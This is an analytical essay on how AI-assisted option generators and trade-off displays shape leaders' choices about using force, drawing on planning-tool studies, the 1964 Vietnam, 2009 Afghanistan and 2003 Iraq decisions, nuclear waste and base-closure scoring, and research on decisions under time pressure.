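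Mission analysis comes before anyone drafts options. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, doing it 36% faster shortens the whole process by only 9%. Control groups would make this a better test than most of the others here, but the summary doesn't give the number of teams, their tasks or who judged the quality. The judges would have needed to look for missing points as well as errors, since omissions were the most common failure when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested AI models on mission analysis.

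These descriptions also leave unclear what a commander sees at the end. "Refining" a course of action could mean showing how each change affects civilian deaths and the risk of war, or improving one plan toward a goal already set in the software.

### Two published designs

Researchers have described some option generators in enough detail to show where value judgments enter. Maathuis's *Multi-Agent System for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* describes three simulated advisers, including a legal adviser, that compare options for a commander. They use a version of AHP that turns each phrase, such as "more important", into a range of numbers instead of a single number. The software averages the advisers' judgments, calculates weights and recommends the option with the highest total.

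The test case is a fictional cyber operation by a coalition of 12 countries to stop terrorists from using a cargo ship loaded with chemical agents. The coalition could shut down the port's power grid, disable its civilian fuel pumps or send the ship off course with false navigation signals. The criteria are simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality. None of them covers whether all 12 countries would support the operation.

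Proportionality is only one of six criteria, so high scores for surprise and stealth could make up for a low score on proportionality, which the law of war doesn't allow. Averaging the weights also dilutes the legal adviser's view. If the legal adviser gave proportionality a weight of 0.60 and the other two each gave it 0.10, the simple average would be 0.27.

Maathuis found that small changes to the advisers' judgments did not alter the ranking. This is reassuring if the advisers were slightly inconsistent, but a new government's judgments might differ from theirs by much more.

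The planner by Schubert and colleagues, which groups similar platoon positions, takes its battle results from US Army tables and ignores terrain and weather. The enemy platoons keep to their planned routes however the fighting goes, so every alternative it displays is based on the assumption that the enemy won't adapt, and changing the weights would not correct this.

### Rankings, lists and trade-offs

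| Tool | What the user gets | Where the priorities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish planning model | All options, ranked | The commander's weights |
| Maathuis's system | Three options, ranked | Simulated advisers |
| DASH 3 tools | A list of options | Not reported |
| Tools in the May 2026 experiment | Options built from ranked pairings | A ranking rule in the software |
| COMPOEX | Simulated effects of each action tried | The user's own judgment |

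A tool that ranks options can hide a lot from a leader, but it is also the easiest kind to make transparent because it already contains weights. Its designers could show the weights as exchange rates, let a leader change them and report the points at which the ranking would flip. The Finnish software already lets users vary the weights within small intervals and see how the ranking changes. Its designers would have to replace the rank-based scores with estimates before the weights could serve as useful exchange rates.

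A list of workable plans leaves the leader freer in one sense, because nobody has told her which to prefer, but it doesn't show her what each plan gives up or why others are missing. By contrast, COMPOEX shows many consequences of each action but leaves the user to work out which combinations are worth comparing.

None of these trials tested a display of the trade-off frontier with exchange rates and flip points, or whether a political leader could reset the weights after seeing a recommendation and get a plan that fitted her priorities better. The Finnish experiment came closest, but its participants were military commanders, who set their weights before seeing the plans and weren't asked to revise them afterwards.

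Researchers could adapt the Finnish design to find out. A serving or former minister would see a recommended plan with its exchange rates and change any she disagreed with. Using the same software, one staff would then plan from her new rates and another from a written statement of the same priorities. A third staff would plan from somebody else's rates. The minister would score all three plans without knowing which was which. Choosing what to show her would be the hard part. A simulator can count lost aircraft within an hour, but it can't determine whether a blockade would have started a wider war, so she would have to judge the plans by their estimates.

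## What political leaders did when shown several options

No head of government has taken part in a trial of a trade-off display, so the nearest evidence comes from real decisions in which a leader received more than one option. In each case, it matters who wrote the list, how much the leader could see of each option's drawbacks, and whether the leader changed anything. The war cases had short lists or simple limits and no weights. Only two decisions used a formal scoring model, one about where to bury nuclear waste and the other about which army bases to close.

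### Vietnam, 1964

On 1 November 1964, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled an American air base in South Vietnam, killing four Americans. President Lyndon Johnson decided not to retaliate. Instead he asked a group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA to review the whole policy and bring him alternatives. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, chaired the group. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's once-secret history of the war, gives the fullest account of the group's work and compares its successive drafts.

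Bundy and John McNaughton of the Pentagon seem to have designed the three options to cover a wide range, but the options became more alike over the month.

| Option | At first | By the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks | The same, plus some low-level pressure on North Vietnam |
| B | Bomb the North more and more heavily, checking results at each step, with talks along the way | Bomb faster and less flexibly, and resist talks |
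| C | Add milder pressure, seek talks and accept that the US might have to compromise | Apply stronger pressure and open any talks by demanding all US objectives |

By then every option included attacks on the North, and none offered a realistic route to negotiations in the near future. Two members of the group complained that the new C was hard to tell from B.

Options A and B made C look moderate. When Johnson's senior advisers met on 24 November, they generally rejected A because it promised only eventual defeat. B had become so rigid that it puzzled even Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs and wanted heavy bombing. He pointed out that the chiefs had not explicitly recommended anything that inflexible. The Pentagon Papers suggest, by inference from the drafts, that the group may have made B harsh partly so that its superiors would dislike it. They also offer a more innocent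 explanation, that the group sped B up to keep it distinct from C, which had become stiffer.

The option of ending the war dropped off the list during a single conversation. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson on 19 November that the planners were studying three alternatives, the first of which was a negotiated settlement "on any basis obtainable". Johnson asked to hear the alternatives again, and William Bundy described the first as continuing as at present and adding reprisals. Nobody at the meeting seems to have remarked on the difference, although the official who took the notes wrote them up five days later and may have left something out. A month earlier, a paper summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note* had listed five options, three of which involved negotiations.

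McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, then warned Johnson that the planners were drifting towards option C and would continue unless the president told them otherwise. He added that work on the case for negotiation and withdrawal had not advanced. The notes record no answer from Johnson on either point. Johnson instead asked for the military to take part in any firm decision, because he could not face the leaders of Congress without having consulted the military.

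The group also softened its clearest statement of what the war might require. A draft of 8 November warned that the US could guarantee a non-communist South Vietnam only by committing itself to whatever it took to defeat North Vietnam, and probably China. The draft said this would almost inevitably mean a ground war on the scale of Korea and might mean using nuclear weapons. Mustin objected that the draft exaggerated the difficulty, and the final paper said only that strong action carried some risk of a larger and "even conceivably major" conflict. The intelligence members had also thought bombing very unlikely to break North Vietnam's will, but after Mustin's objections the final estimate put more emphasis on the damage bombing would do. A president who read only the final papers could not have known that either judgment had been revised.

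At least one participant, Harold Ford, wanted the group to look harder at a strengthened version of A. Ford was the CIA's member of the group, and he wrote *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (Ford, 1964) for the head of the CIA while the group was still meeting. In it, he called C the "recommended" option and thought it would probably end in stalemate.

Johnson never chose among A, B and C. His advisers merged an extended A and the opening moves of C into a single two-phase plan and recommended that. On 1 December he approved the first phase, about a month of slightly increased pressure, but accepted the bombing of the North only in principle. He changed the terms by making the bombing depend on reforms by South Vietnam's government. But the reforms failed, several of his advisers decided by the end of January that the bombing should go ahead anyway, and it did in February.

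The Pentagon Papers conclude that this process ruled out "any real Presidential choice among viable options". The choice of C, the middle option, fits the compromise effect. But most of the group already preferred gradual pressure, and some had been proposing it for months, so they might have recommended it whatever the other options were. Johnson may also have influenced which options he was shown, since the Pentagon Papers say that the group was probably getting some guidance from the White House as it narrowed them. If so, the planners left out withdrawal because they believed he did not want to see it.

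### Afghanistan, 2009

In autumn 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, gave President Barack Obama three main options. The smallest was to send about 10,000 more troops, mainly to train Afghan forces. The others were to send about 40,000 or 85,000 for a campaign to protect the population from the Taliban. McChrystal wanted 40,000.

Bob Woodward, who interviewed many of the participants for his book *Obama's Wars*, describes Obama complaining that he had really received only one option, since hardly anyone supported the smallest and the US didn't have the troops for the largest. Vice President Joe Biden preferred a narrower effort against al-Qaeda, and General James Cartwright, the second most senior officer on the Joint Chiefs, worked out a version that needed about 20,000 troops. According to Woodward, Cartwright's superior, Admiral Mike Mullen,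 did not want to send that version to the White House.

Robert Gates, the defense secretary, gives a different account in his memoir, *Duty*. He accepts that senior officers said too much in public while Obama was deciding, but denies that they planned to pressure him into a decision. He thought the White House was too quick to suspect such a plan. Gates had suggested a troop number close to the one Obama chose.

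Obama sent 30,000 troops and announced that they would start to come home in July 2011. Neither the number nor the date was among McChrystal's three options, so Obama changed his options more than Johnson had. The date arguably mattered more than the number. McChrystal's options differed mainly in how many troops they needed, and none let Obama express how much he valued a shorter war. By setting a deadline, he in effect added the war's length as a criterion.

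Obama could create a new option more easily than the leader in the island example could, because a government can send 30,000 troops instead of 40,000 but can't carry out part of a raid. But the smaller number also changed the plan. McChrystal had based his figure on the area he meant to protect, so someone had to decide what the smaller force would leave undone. A leader who changes a number should ask for revised estimates before giving the order.

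### Whether options or guidance should come first

Leaders can end up with few options even when no one is trying to limit their choices. Davidson (2013), in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, treats the frustration between presidents and their military advisers as perennial and mutual. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) describes a circular problem that Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official, identified. Civilians want to see options before they give clear guidance, while officers expect clear guidance before they develop options. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, a later report that she wrote with two colleagues, adds that civilians expect a conversation in which they see several options within a short time, but they often don't get one.

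The pattern fits Afghanistan fairly well. McChrystal had some reason to think Obama had already settled on a broad counterinsurgency strategy that March, so he worked out what it would require. Obama wanted to use the options to decide whether he still believed in the strategy. Each could sincerely think the other was failing to do his job. NDU Press (2020) reports that a National Defense University team studying the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan found many such struggles, marked by misunderstanding and a lack of trust.

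A trade-off display could help break this circle, since a staff can look for the frontier without knowing the leader's weights. The leader can then react to concrete plans, which is easier than giving abstract guidance. But the staff still needs to know which criteria to use, and Obama's deadline suggests that leaders may notice an important one only after seeing what the options lack. The officers' complaint is also reasonable. Developing a plan that forces can carry out takes a lot of work, and most of it is wasted if the president wanted something else. It would make sense to start with rough sketches of very different options, ask the leader which to keep, and develop only those in detail.

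Showing leaders several options works less well if they are bargaining with the military. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with Military*, argues that researchers who study presidents and the military have written little about how a leader can prevent disagreements. In a bargain, each side has a reason to hide what it would settle for. An officer who knows that the president will accept 30,000 troops has no reason to develop a plan for 20,000.

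### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the US government made one trade-off explicit by requiring commanders to get approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved, according to a military briefing after the invasion that Gordon (2003) reported in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*.

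The limit may have been a formality, since Rumsfeld could see the expected deaths and never decided that they were too many. It may also have led planners to drop or redesign strikes they thought he would refuse, so that those strikes never reached him.

Some evidence supports the second reading. A senior official at US Central Command told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points. "Many were thrown out, many were mitigated," the official said, and between 24 and 28 targets with high expected civilian harm remained. Officers briefed these up to President George W. Bush, explaining each target's purpose and how many civilians would be hurt even if everything went well. US forces hit 20 of them.

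This shows that planners removed a lot of risk, but it doesn't show that the rule made them do it, because they had other reasons to spare civilians, including the law of war. Many of the 11,000 aim points may never have threatened large numbers of people, so there is no way to calculate how many high-harm strikes the screening stopped. The two accounts also don't match exactly. The 24 to 28 targets may be only those chosen well before the war, while the 50 or more proposals may include later targets or several strikes on the same one.

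The planners' own estimates could show whether the rule had an effect. If it did, the estimates should cluster just below 30, with a gap just above. Comparing the estimates for the strikes just below 30 with the actual deaths would then show whether the planners had made those strikes safer, by using smaller bombs or attacking at night, or had only lowered the estimates. If they had only lowered the estimates, the rule would be worse than no rule, because Rumsfeld would wrongly believe that he was controlling the number of deaths.

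A limit on each strike also doesn't account for total deaths across the campaign. Fifty strikes expected to kill 31 people each would all go to Rumsfeld, but he would see none of a hundred strikes expected to kill 20 each, even though the hundred would kill more people in total (2,000 rather than 1,550). To judge whether the air war was worth the civilian deaths, a president needs the total as well as the worst cases.

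The rule also depended on someone making a proper estimate. Human Rights Watch judged that the process worked well for most targets planned in advance. The main exception was a series of 50 hurried strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders. Central Command did not make adequate estimates for some of these strikes because it thought there was no time. None of the 50 strikes killed its intended target. The investigators looked closely at four and counted 42 dead civilians.

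### Five nuclear waste sites, 1986

No one published the weights leaders gave to competing goals in these war decisions, so outsiders can only guess how much of one goal each leader was giving up for another. The US Department of Energy did publish its analysis when it had to choose where to bury the country's most radioactive waste. The law required the energy secretary to nominate at least five sites and recommend three to the president for detailed study.

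The department's analysts scored the five sites on cost and on health, environmental and social effects while the repository was operating, and on leaks of radioactive material for up to 100,000 years after it closed. Five of the department's managers supplied the value judgments. Hanford in Washington State came last overall, but the secretary, John Herrington, recommended it along with Yucca Mountain in Nevada and Deaf Smith County in Texas. ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that the president had approved all three.

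The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains why Herrington departed from the ranking. Based on the managers' judgments, all five sites scored almost equally well for the period after closure, between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100, so the order depended on effects before closure, mainly cost. The department's own guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations, and leaving it out moved Hanford from last to first.

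| Site | Overall rank | Rank without cost or effects after closure | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 2 | 4 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 4 | 5 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The three recommended sites are the top three in the ranking without cost. Herrington's objection to cost is weaker than it sounds. Calling cost one of the least important considerations, without saying how much money is at stake, repeats the mistake that Parnell and Trainor describe. If the sites differ by billions of dollars and only a few expected deaths, cost can reasonably decide the order even for someone who puts a very high value on each life. If Herrington thought the managers had set the wrong dollar value on a life, he could have proposed another. Leaving cost out gives it a weight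 of zero, which hardly anyone would defend as a policy. It would be more useful to know how low the weight on cost must be for Hanford to reach the top three.

He had a better argument for Hanford. The law required him to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable, in case one kind proved unsuitable. Hanford was the only site in basalt and Yucca Mountain the only one in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, while the other three were in salt. The most varied set of three therefore included Hanford. A model that scores each site separately can't account for the variety of a set, just as a ranking of single military options can't show which two would make good backups for each other.

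If variety settled the first two places, whether cost was counted mattered mainly for the third. Richton Dome ranked above Deaf Smith County only when cost was counted. It also had the best health and safety score of the five sites. A resident of Deaf Smith County could learn this from the published rankings and ask Herrington to justify his decision. With only a recommendation, the resident could have disputed his conclusion but not the comparisons behind it.

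The scale used to score safety after closure also had a large effect. The guidelines said that this safety should matter most, but the department judged that once leaks were far below the legal limit, reducing them further had little practical value. Hanford's expected leaks over 10,000 years were 0.2% of the limit and the best site's were 0.01%, so a twentyfold difference barely affected the scores. That judgment seems sensible for such small amounts, but it meant that safety after closure hardly affected how the sites compared.

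Publication also let outsiders apply their own values. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, repeated part of the exercise with 15 university students in place of the department's managers. For effects before closure, the students' judgments put Richton Dome first, followed by Deaf Smith County, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon. Cost mattered much less to the students than to the managers, and some students couldn't name a price that would be too high. Yet both groups' judgments put the same three sites ahead of Hanford. This suggests that ordinary differences in values would not have led to Hanford's selection without the argument about rock types.

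Only three students provided the values for each criterion in the rerun, which also kept the department's own ratings of the sites. Weiner and Quiggle consider the reuse of those ratings probably the rerun's greatest flaw.

The openness did not last either. In 1987 Congress dropped every site except Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle write that no methodical analysis supported that decision and that it apparently rested on political feasibility alone. Because the weights had been published, people could hold Herrington to account for departing from them, but Congress didn't have to use any weights at all.

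### Army bases, 2005

The US Army also used weights to help decide which bases to close in 2005. *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* describes a new way of setting these weights, based on both how important a measure was and how much the bases differed on it. This avoids the problem with Herrington's "least important" cost. An independent commission accepted 95% of the Army's recommendations, and the Army expected them to save $1.5 billion a year.

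The acceptance rate supports the weights less than it appears to. By law, the commission could change a recommendation only if it found that the Pentagon had departed substantially from the official criteria, so the Army's recommendations stood by default. The commission also could not replace those criteria with its own.

The timing of publication may be the more useful lesson. The Pentagon published its draft criteria for comment in December 2003, well over a year before it named any bases. Congress's auditors found the criteria generally sound, but questioned whether they would capture the full costs of restructuring and of cleaning up polluted land. At that stage nobody knew which towns would lose a base, so it was harder to choose criteria to protect a particular one. By contrast, when critics of the nuclear waste ranking argued about cost, everyone already knew that leaving cost out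 would help Hanford.

A defence ministry could do the same with the criteria for military options. It could publish or privately agree on a list, including civilian deaths, the risk of a wider war and the effects on allies, before a crisis leads officials to favour a particular plan. The ministry would need to allow additions to the list, since it can't foresee everything a leader cares about.

Congress also required itself and the president to accept or reject the commission's whole list, so members never had to vote on individual bases. Most members probably agreed that some bases should close, but hardly any wanted to be on record as closing one in their own district. They were willing to let the public see the criteria as long as someone else applied them.

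### Why leaders may prefer vague trade-offs

A leader who spells out a trade-off can lose allies, while a vague policy can hold together people who disagree. Base closures are a mild example. Most of Johnson's advisers came to support some kind of pressure on North Vietnam, but the Pentagon Papers show that they did so for different reasons. The military wanted to cut supply routes and destroy the North's capacity to fight. Most civilian officials, though not George Ball of the State Department, wanted to push the North gradually towards a settlement on American terms. Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, hoped to reduce the flow of fighters from the North and raise morale in the South.

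A table of estimates would have made these differences hard to ignore. A light bombing campaign might do fairly well on morale and badly on destroying supplies, so the advisers would have had to say which they cared about. Johnson might have learned that his consensus was several different policies. He might also have lost the consensus just when he needed the military's support to satisfy Congress.

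Some officials also believe that writing down a less ambitious goal makes failure more likely. The group's early papers listed positions to fall back on if the US could not save South Vietnam, such as holding on long enough to strengthen the rest of Asia. Mustin objected that there was no alternative to holding the country, and the group reduced the fallback positions to a minor part of its final paper. His worry had some basis, because Hanoi would have had more reason to keep fighting if it had learned that Washington was preparing explanations for defeat. But playing down the fallback positions also kept Johnson from comparing the consequences of defeat with what it would take to avoid it.

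Leaders have reason to hide from an enemy how many deaths they would accept to achieve a goal. If the enemy learns that a government will accept no more than 500, it knows how many people it must kill to make that government give up. Leaders can still work out these figures if they keep them secret. Domestic politics is a more serious obstacle, because leaders can avoid the risk of an embarrassing leak by never working out the figures at all.

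A vague policy also leaves a leader room to change course. The two-phase plan, however, helped to limit Johnson's options, even though his advisers had liked it partly because they thought it would keep them open. American envoys had told allied governments to expect attacks on the North, and those expectations added to the pressure to carry out the second phase. If the December papers had named the conditions under which the US would stop, Johnson could at least have cited them when his own condition went unmet.

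### Memoirs, drafts and missing comparisons

All these cases come from the United States, and they are not a random sample. People write about the options a leader was shown when the decision went badly or when somebody leaked the papers, so cases that went well are probably missing. The government officially released the Pentagon Papers chapter in 2011, 47 years after Bundy's group met. Similar papers on the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 could take as long to come out. Until they do, accounts of the options and risks that advisers presented to President Trump before the war will be hard to check.

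Drafts are better evidence than participants' memories. Obama's aides had reason to describe a president who resisted his generals, and Gates had reason to defend the officers who worked for him. By comparing drafts, a reader can see without relying on a memoir that the warning about a war on the scale of Korea was in the paper of 8 November but missing from the final one.

But even perfect records can't show what a leader would have done with a better set of options. In *The Irony of Vietnam*, Gelb and Betts (1979) studied declassified documents on the war and concluded that American presidents and their advisers knew the costs of both fighting and leaving, and kept choosing a middle course. If that is right, a clear display of the trade-offs might have changed little in 1964.

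Showing a president a neglected option can't make him want to consider it. At the meeting of 19 November, Johnson heard that the case for negotiation and withdrawal had made little progress, and the notes don't show him asking for it. He may have assumed that it was coming, or already known its arguments.

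## Decisions made in minutes or hours

Johnson's planners had most of November 1964 to work on their three options, and Obama's review of Afghanistan took much of an autumn. Many decisions about using force must be made much faster, and haste affects some parts of a trade-off display more than others.

### The steps that software can shorten

Before a leader can use a display, somebody has to generate the options and estimate their consequences. The leader then has to state priorities, read the display and discuss it with others. AI mainly speeds up the work done before the leader gets involved. In the DASH experiments, tools produced options in seconds, while people took about a quarter of an hour. *Media Monitor* relays a claim that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled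 Battle Management and Targeting* announced targeting agents that scan intelligence continuously and are meant to give commanders options "within seconds".

Suppose a government has six hours to respond to the seizure of the island. Its staff spends two hours generating options and two more estimating their consequences. The leader spends half an hour on her priorities and 15 minutes reading, and her cabinet talks for 75 minutes. If software cuts each of the staff's two jobs to five minutes, the whole process takes two hours and ten minutes, and the leader and cabinet's share of the time rises from a third to 92%. Making the software ten times faster again would save only nine more minutes.

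AI can help a little with the rest. It can pick the question about priorities that is most likely to settle the choice, and it can summarise a long briefing, although whoever designs the summary decides what the leader doesn't see. It can't make ministers listen to one another or get an allied government to answer a call. Reading also takes longer than it may seem. In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, 398 people facing emergency scenarios took about 25 seconds to understand each situation and six to decide. Software that produces ten options instead of three gives a leader more to read, which could slow the decision.

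### What people leave out when they hurry

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, trace much of the research on hurried choices to the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. In the 1980s, the three hid the facts about each option behind boxes on a computer screen to record which facts people looked at and in what order. In one experiment, 16 students chose among gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. Under the limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, looked at each more briefly and spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome.

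This can be a sensible way to adapt. In the same researchers' simulations, full weighing did badly when time ran out early, because it often covered some options thoroughly and others not at all. Rules that checked every option on one or two criteria did better. A hurried briefing should therefore probably give the main figures for all the plans before the details of any.

Later experiments also found that a single criterion can dominate a quick choice. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, people relied mostly on one feature when they had to answer fast and considered others when they had more time. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, people chose between less money sooner and more money later. Time pressure increased the head start of whichever attribute a person tended to process first, and choices shifted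 with it. The order of the columns on a display may therefore matter more in a crisis.

Different shortcuts can also lead to different plans. These are the results for the island:

| Shortcut | Plan |
|---|---|
| Look only at deaths | Air strikes |
| Count the criteria on which one plan beats another | Blockade |
| Take the first plan with no more than 500 deaths and a 12% war risk | Raid |

The leader's weights favour the blockade. If she runs short of time and compares the plans only on deaths, the criterion she considers most important, she will choose a plan she would have rejected after weighing all three criteria. Counting the criteria that favour each plan leads her to the blockade, but only by luck, because it gives allies the same weight as lives.

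The format of a display can affect which shortcut people can use. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) told some people to compare two countries' economies by the most important statistic on which they differed, and others to count which country won on more statistics. The seven statistics appeared as ticks and crosses in a changing order. With a two-second limit, people who were counting followed their rule as well as before, but those looking for the most important statistic often failed. A format that made that statistic easy to find and counting difficult reversed the result. A colour-coded scorecard closely resembles the first format, so a hurried leader may count the green cells and unintentionally give every criterion equal weight.

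Time pressure doesn't always stop people from making trade-offs. Atun and colleagues gave 54 people three to five seconds to choose between two job candidates rated on three to five criteria. In some choices, one candidate was better on the most important criterion, but the other was better when all the criteria were weighed together. Between 63% and 69% of participants mostly chose the candidate who was better overall. They typically answered in about 1.5 seconds, and people who relied on the most important criterion were not significantly faster.

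But the experimenters had supplied the weights and kept them on view beside all the ratings. People only had to apply those priorities quickly, which is much easier than working out their own. This is some of the best evidence for settling a leader's priorities before a crisis and showing them next to the estimates.

Haste may also weaken one of the biases found in the display experiments. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a study in which people had between two and eight seconds to view three options. The decoy and compromise effects shrank as the time got shorter. But the shares choosing each option also became more alike, which suggests that people were distinguishing less between good and bad options. According to *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people short of time rely more on the gist of an option than on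 its exact figures. Describing the same plan as sparing 400 people or as killing 200 could therefore affect the decision, so a staff should agree on standard wording in advance.

### Acting on the first workable plan

Experienced commanders often don't compare options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They found signs that the commander had compared options in fewer than 12% of 156 decisions. In more than 80%, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that usually suits it. If commanders have any doubt, they imagine how the action would play out, and consider another only if they see a problem.

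The interviewers first looked for signs that the commanders had compared options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, which makes the result more convincing. But the interviewers relied on the commanders' memories, and often had to infer the alternatives because the commanders did not think of themselves as choosing. The percentages also can't show whether comparing options would have led to better decisions.

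*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's company ShadowBox Training, reports that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. Most of the decisions that were not recognition-primed came from a single incident that lasted several days, in which the firefighters lacked experience and called in consultants. ShadowBox considers this incident atypical and not very relevant to training, but it is probably the most relevant case in the study for a head of government facing a war.

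Quick decisions also depend on priorities settled earlier. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a commander who sent his crew into an apartment building to put out a fire. When he saw that the fire had reached the top floor, he told them to stop fighting it and search for people. The building was gutted, but everyone got out. He didn't have to work out how to weigh property against lives, because firefighters already agree that lives come first. A cabinet has no such agreement on how many deaths are equivalent to a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of war.

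Recognition can fail when a new situation resembles a familiar one. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner et al., 2026) discusses a 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The crews treated it as an ordinary building fire, not realising how quickly the stored ammonium nitrate could explode. The explosion killed several firefighters.

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when each of them was right. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had enough opportunity to learn it. A fire commander usually meets both conditions, and a fighter controller who has handled hundreds of intercepts may too. A president deciding whether a rival would fight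 over an island meets neither, even if he or she feels confident.

A longer comparison isn't always worth the delay. By the leader's weights, the blockade is better than air strikes by the equivalent of 80 deaths. If each hour of delay adds 30 deaths to both plans, comparing them for more than two hours and 40 minutes would do more harm than choosing air strikes immediately. *When time is money* reports a similar problem in experiments where delay reduced the reward. People earned less when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed to save effort. A staff should therefore tell the leader how much harm to expect from each hour of delay, as well as from each plan.

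### A troop increase, a retaliatory strike and a nuclear warning

A leader who has months to decide, as Obama did, has time to use a full display of the trade-offs. Obama's options were limited by what the military offered and what his advisers supported. Faster software could still help in such cases. When Obama settled on 30,000 troops instead of 40,000, a planning tool might have shown him during the meeting which districts the smaller force would have to leave unprotected.

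Leaders may have hours or days to decide on a retaliatory strike. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites. He said the next day that he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due, after asking how many people would die and being told 150. He thought that was disproportionate to the loss of a drone. By his account, a single estimate and a simple comparison were enough to change his decision, but they came up only at the last moment.

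A government with six hours has time for a scorecard with three or four options, a range beside each uncertain estimate, and a few questions about how much of one goal the leader would give up for another. It probably doesn't have time to develop a new plan that forces can carry out, so if the leader rejects every option, her main alternative is to wait. Discussion is the easiest step to cut, because a leader can give an order without it, but cutting it removes the chance for a minister to point out a missing criterion.

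A nuclear missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than half as long. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, who may then have only minutes to decide how to respond.

The early plans gave a president little to choose from, even if he had time to read them. On 13 September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed President John F. Kennedy on SIOP-62, the American plan for nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the declassified briefing in 1987. The plan's options differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare, and therefore how many weapons they could launch. Their aims were not clearly different. Lemnitzer also warned that too many options would cause confusion and make success less certain.

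The next version separated attacks on Soviet nuclear forces from attacks on other military targets and on cities. In 1974 President Richard Nixon ordered planners to develop smaller options as well. These changes gave presidents more control over what they would destroy, but also more options to read through. Robert Patterson, an officer who carried President Bill Clinton's briefcase of nuclear options, compared them to a diner's breakfast menu. The briefcase's current contents are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include estimated deaths or the chance of further escalation.

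The menu has to be short so that a leader has time to think after reading it. Suppose a president has six minutes, and the display shows five options on four criteria. Reading 20 estimates at ten seconds each would take 200 of the 360 seconds. That would leave less than three minutes to think about them, ask questions and consider whether the warning was real. Warnings can be false, as in November 1979, when data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack.

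The most important trade-off may therefore be between acting now and waiting. Waiting could mean losing land-based missiles to an incoming attack, but submarines at sea could still retaliate, and acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A menu of ways to attack should also include the option to wait, with an estimate of which forces would survive. Forces that can survive an attack also give a president more control than a faster display does, because they make waiting less risky.

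### Setting priorities in advance

A leader's staff can ask about her priorities before a crisis, in case there is no time during one. For example, the planners received the Finnish commanders' weights before starting work. A staff should store exchange rates between objectives instead of weights, in case somebody later changes the scales.

A leader can also set limits. *Rules of engagement* are orders governing when forces may use violence and against whom. They can include limits such as the requirement that strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians be referred to Rumsfeld. People can quickly check whether a plan stays within a limit, even if communications fail, but more than one plan may do so.

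A staff could also save time by calculating the frontier before the crisis. It could find the best plans for several combinations of weather, enemy movements and available bases, then retrieve the ones that match the situation. Three levels of enemy readiness, four combinations of bases and two kinds of weather make 24 cases. With three options in each, the staff would have to keep 72 plans up to date, and the real crisis may still match none of the cases.

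Drury and colleagues describe a version of this for fire services that sorts simulation results into a playbook. An incident commander looks up the current conditions and sees which action tends to work. However, experts first decide what level of cost separates a good outcome from a bad one, so the playbook contains their priorities as well as the simulated results. A stored frontier avoids this problem because it keeps every undominated plan. If the leader changes her mind, the staff can apply her new exchange rates without rerunning the simulations.

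### When stored priorities no longer fit

A prime minister may say in a calm meeting that she would accept 30 deaths to lower the chance of a wider war by one percentage point, then find during a real crisis that she would accept only 20. If she still values an ally at 40 deaths, the blockade is the better option at her stored rate of 30, but air strikes are better at 20.

Neither answer is automatically right. She may now understand something she didn't in the calm meeting, such as what it means to order soldiers to their deaths. She may also be tired, angry or frightened. Her staff should show her the old rate and the reasons she gave for it, so that she can compare her first reaction with them, and then let her change the rate.

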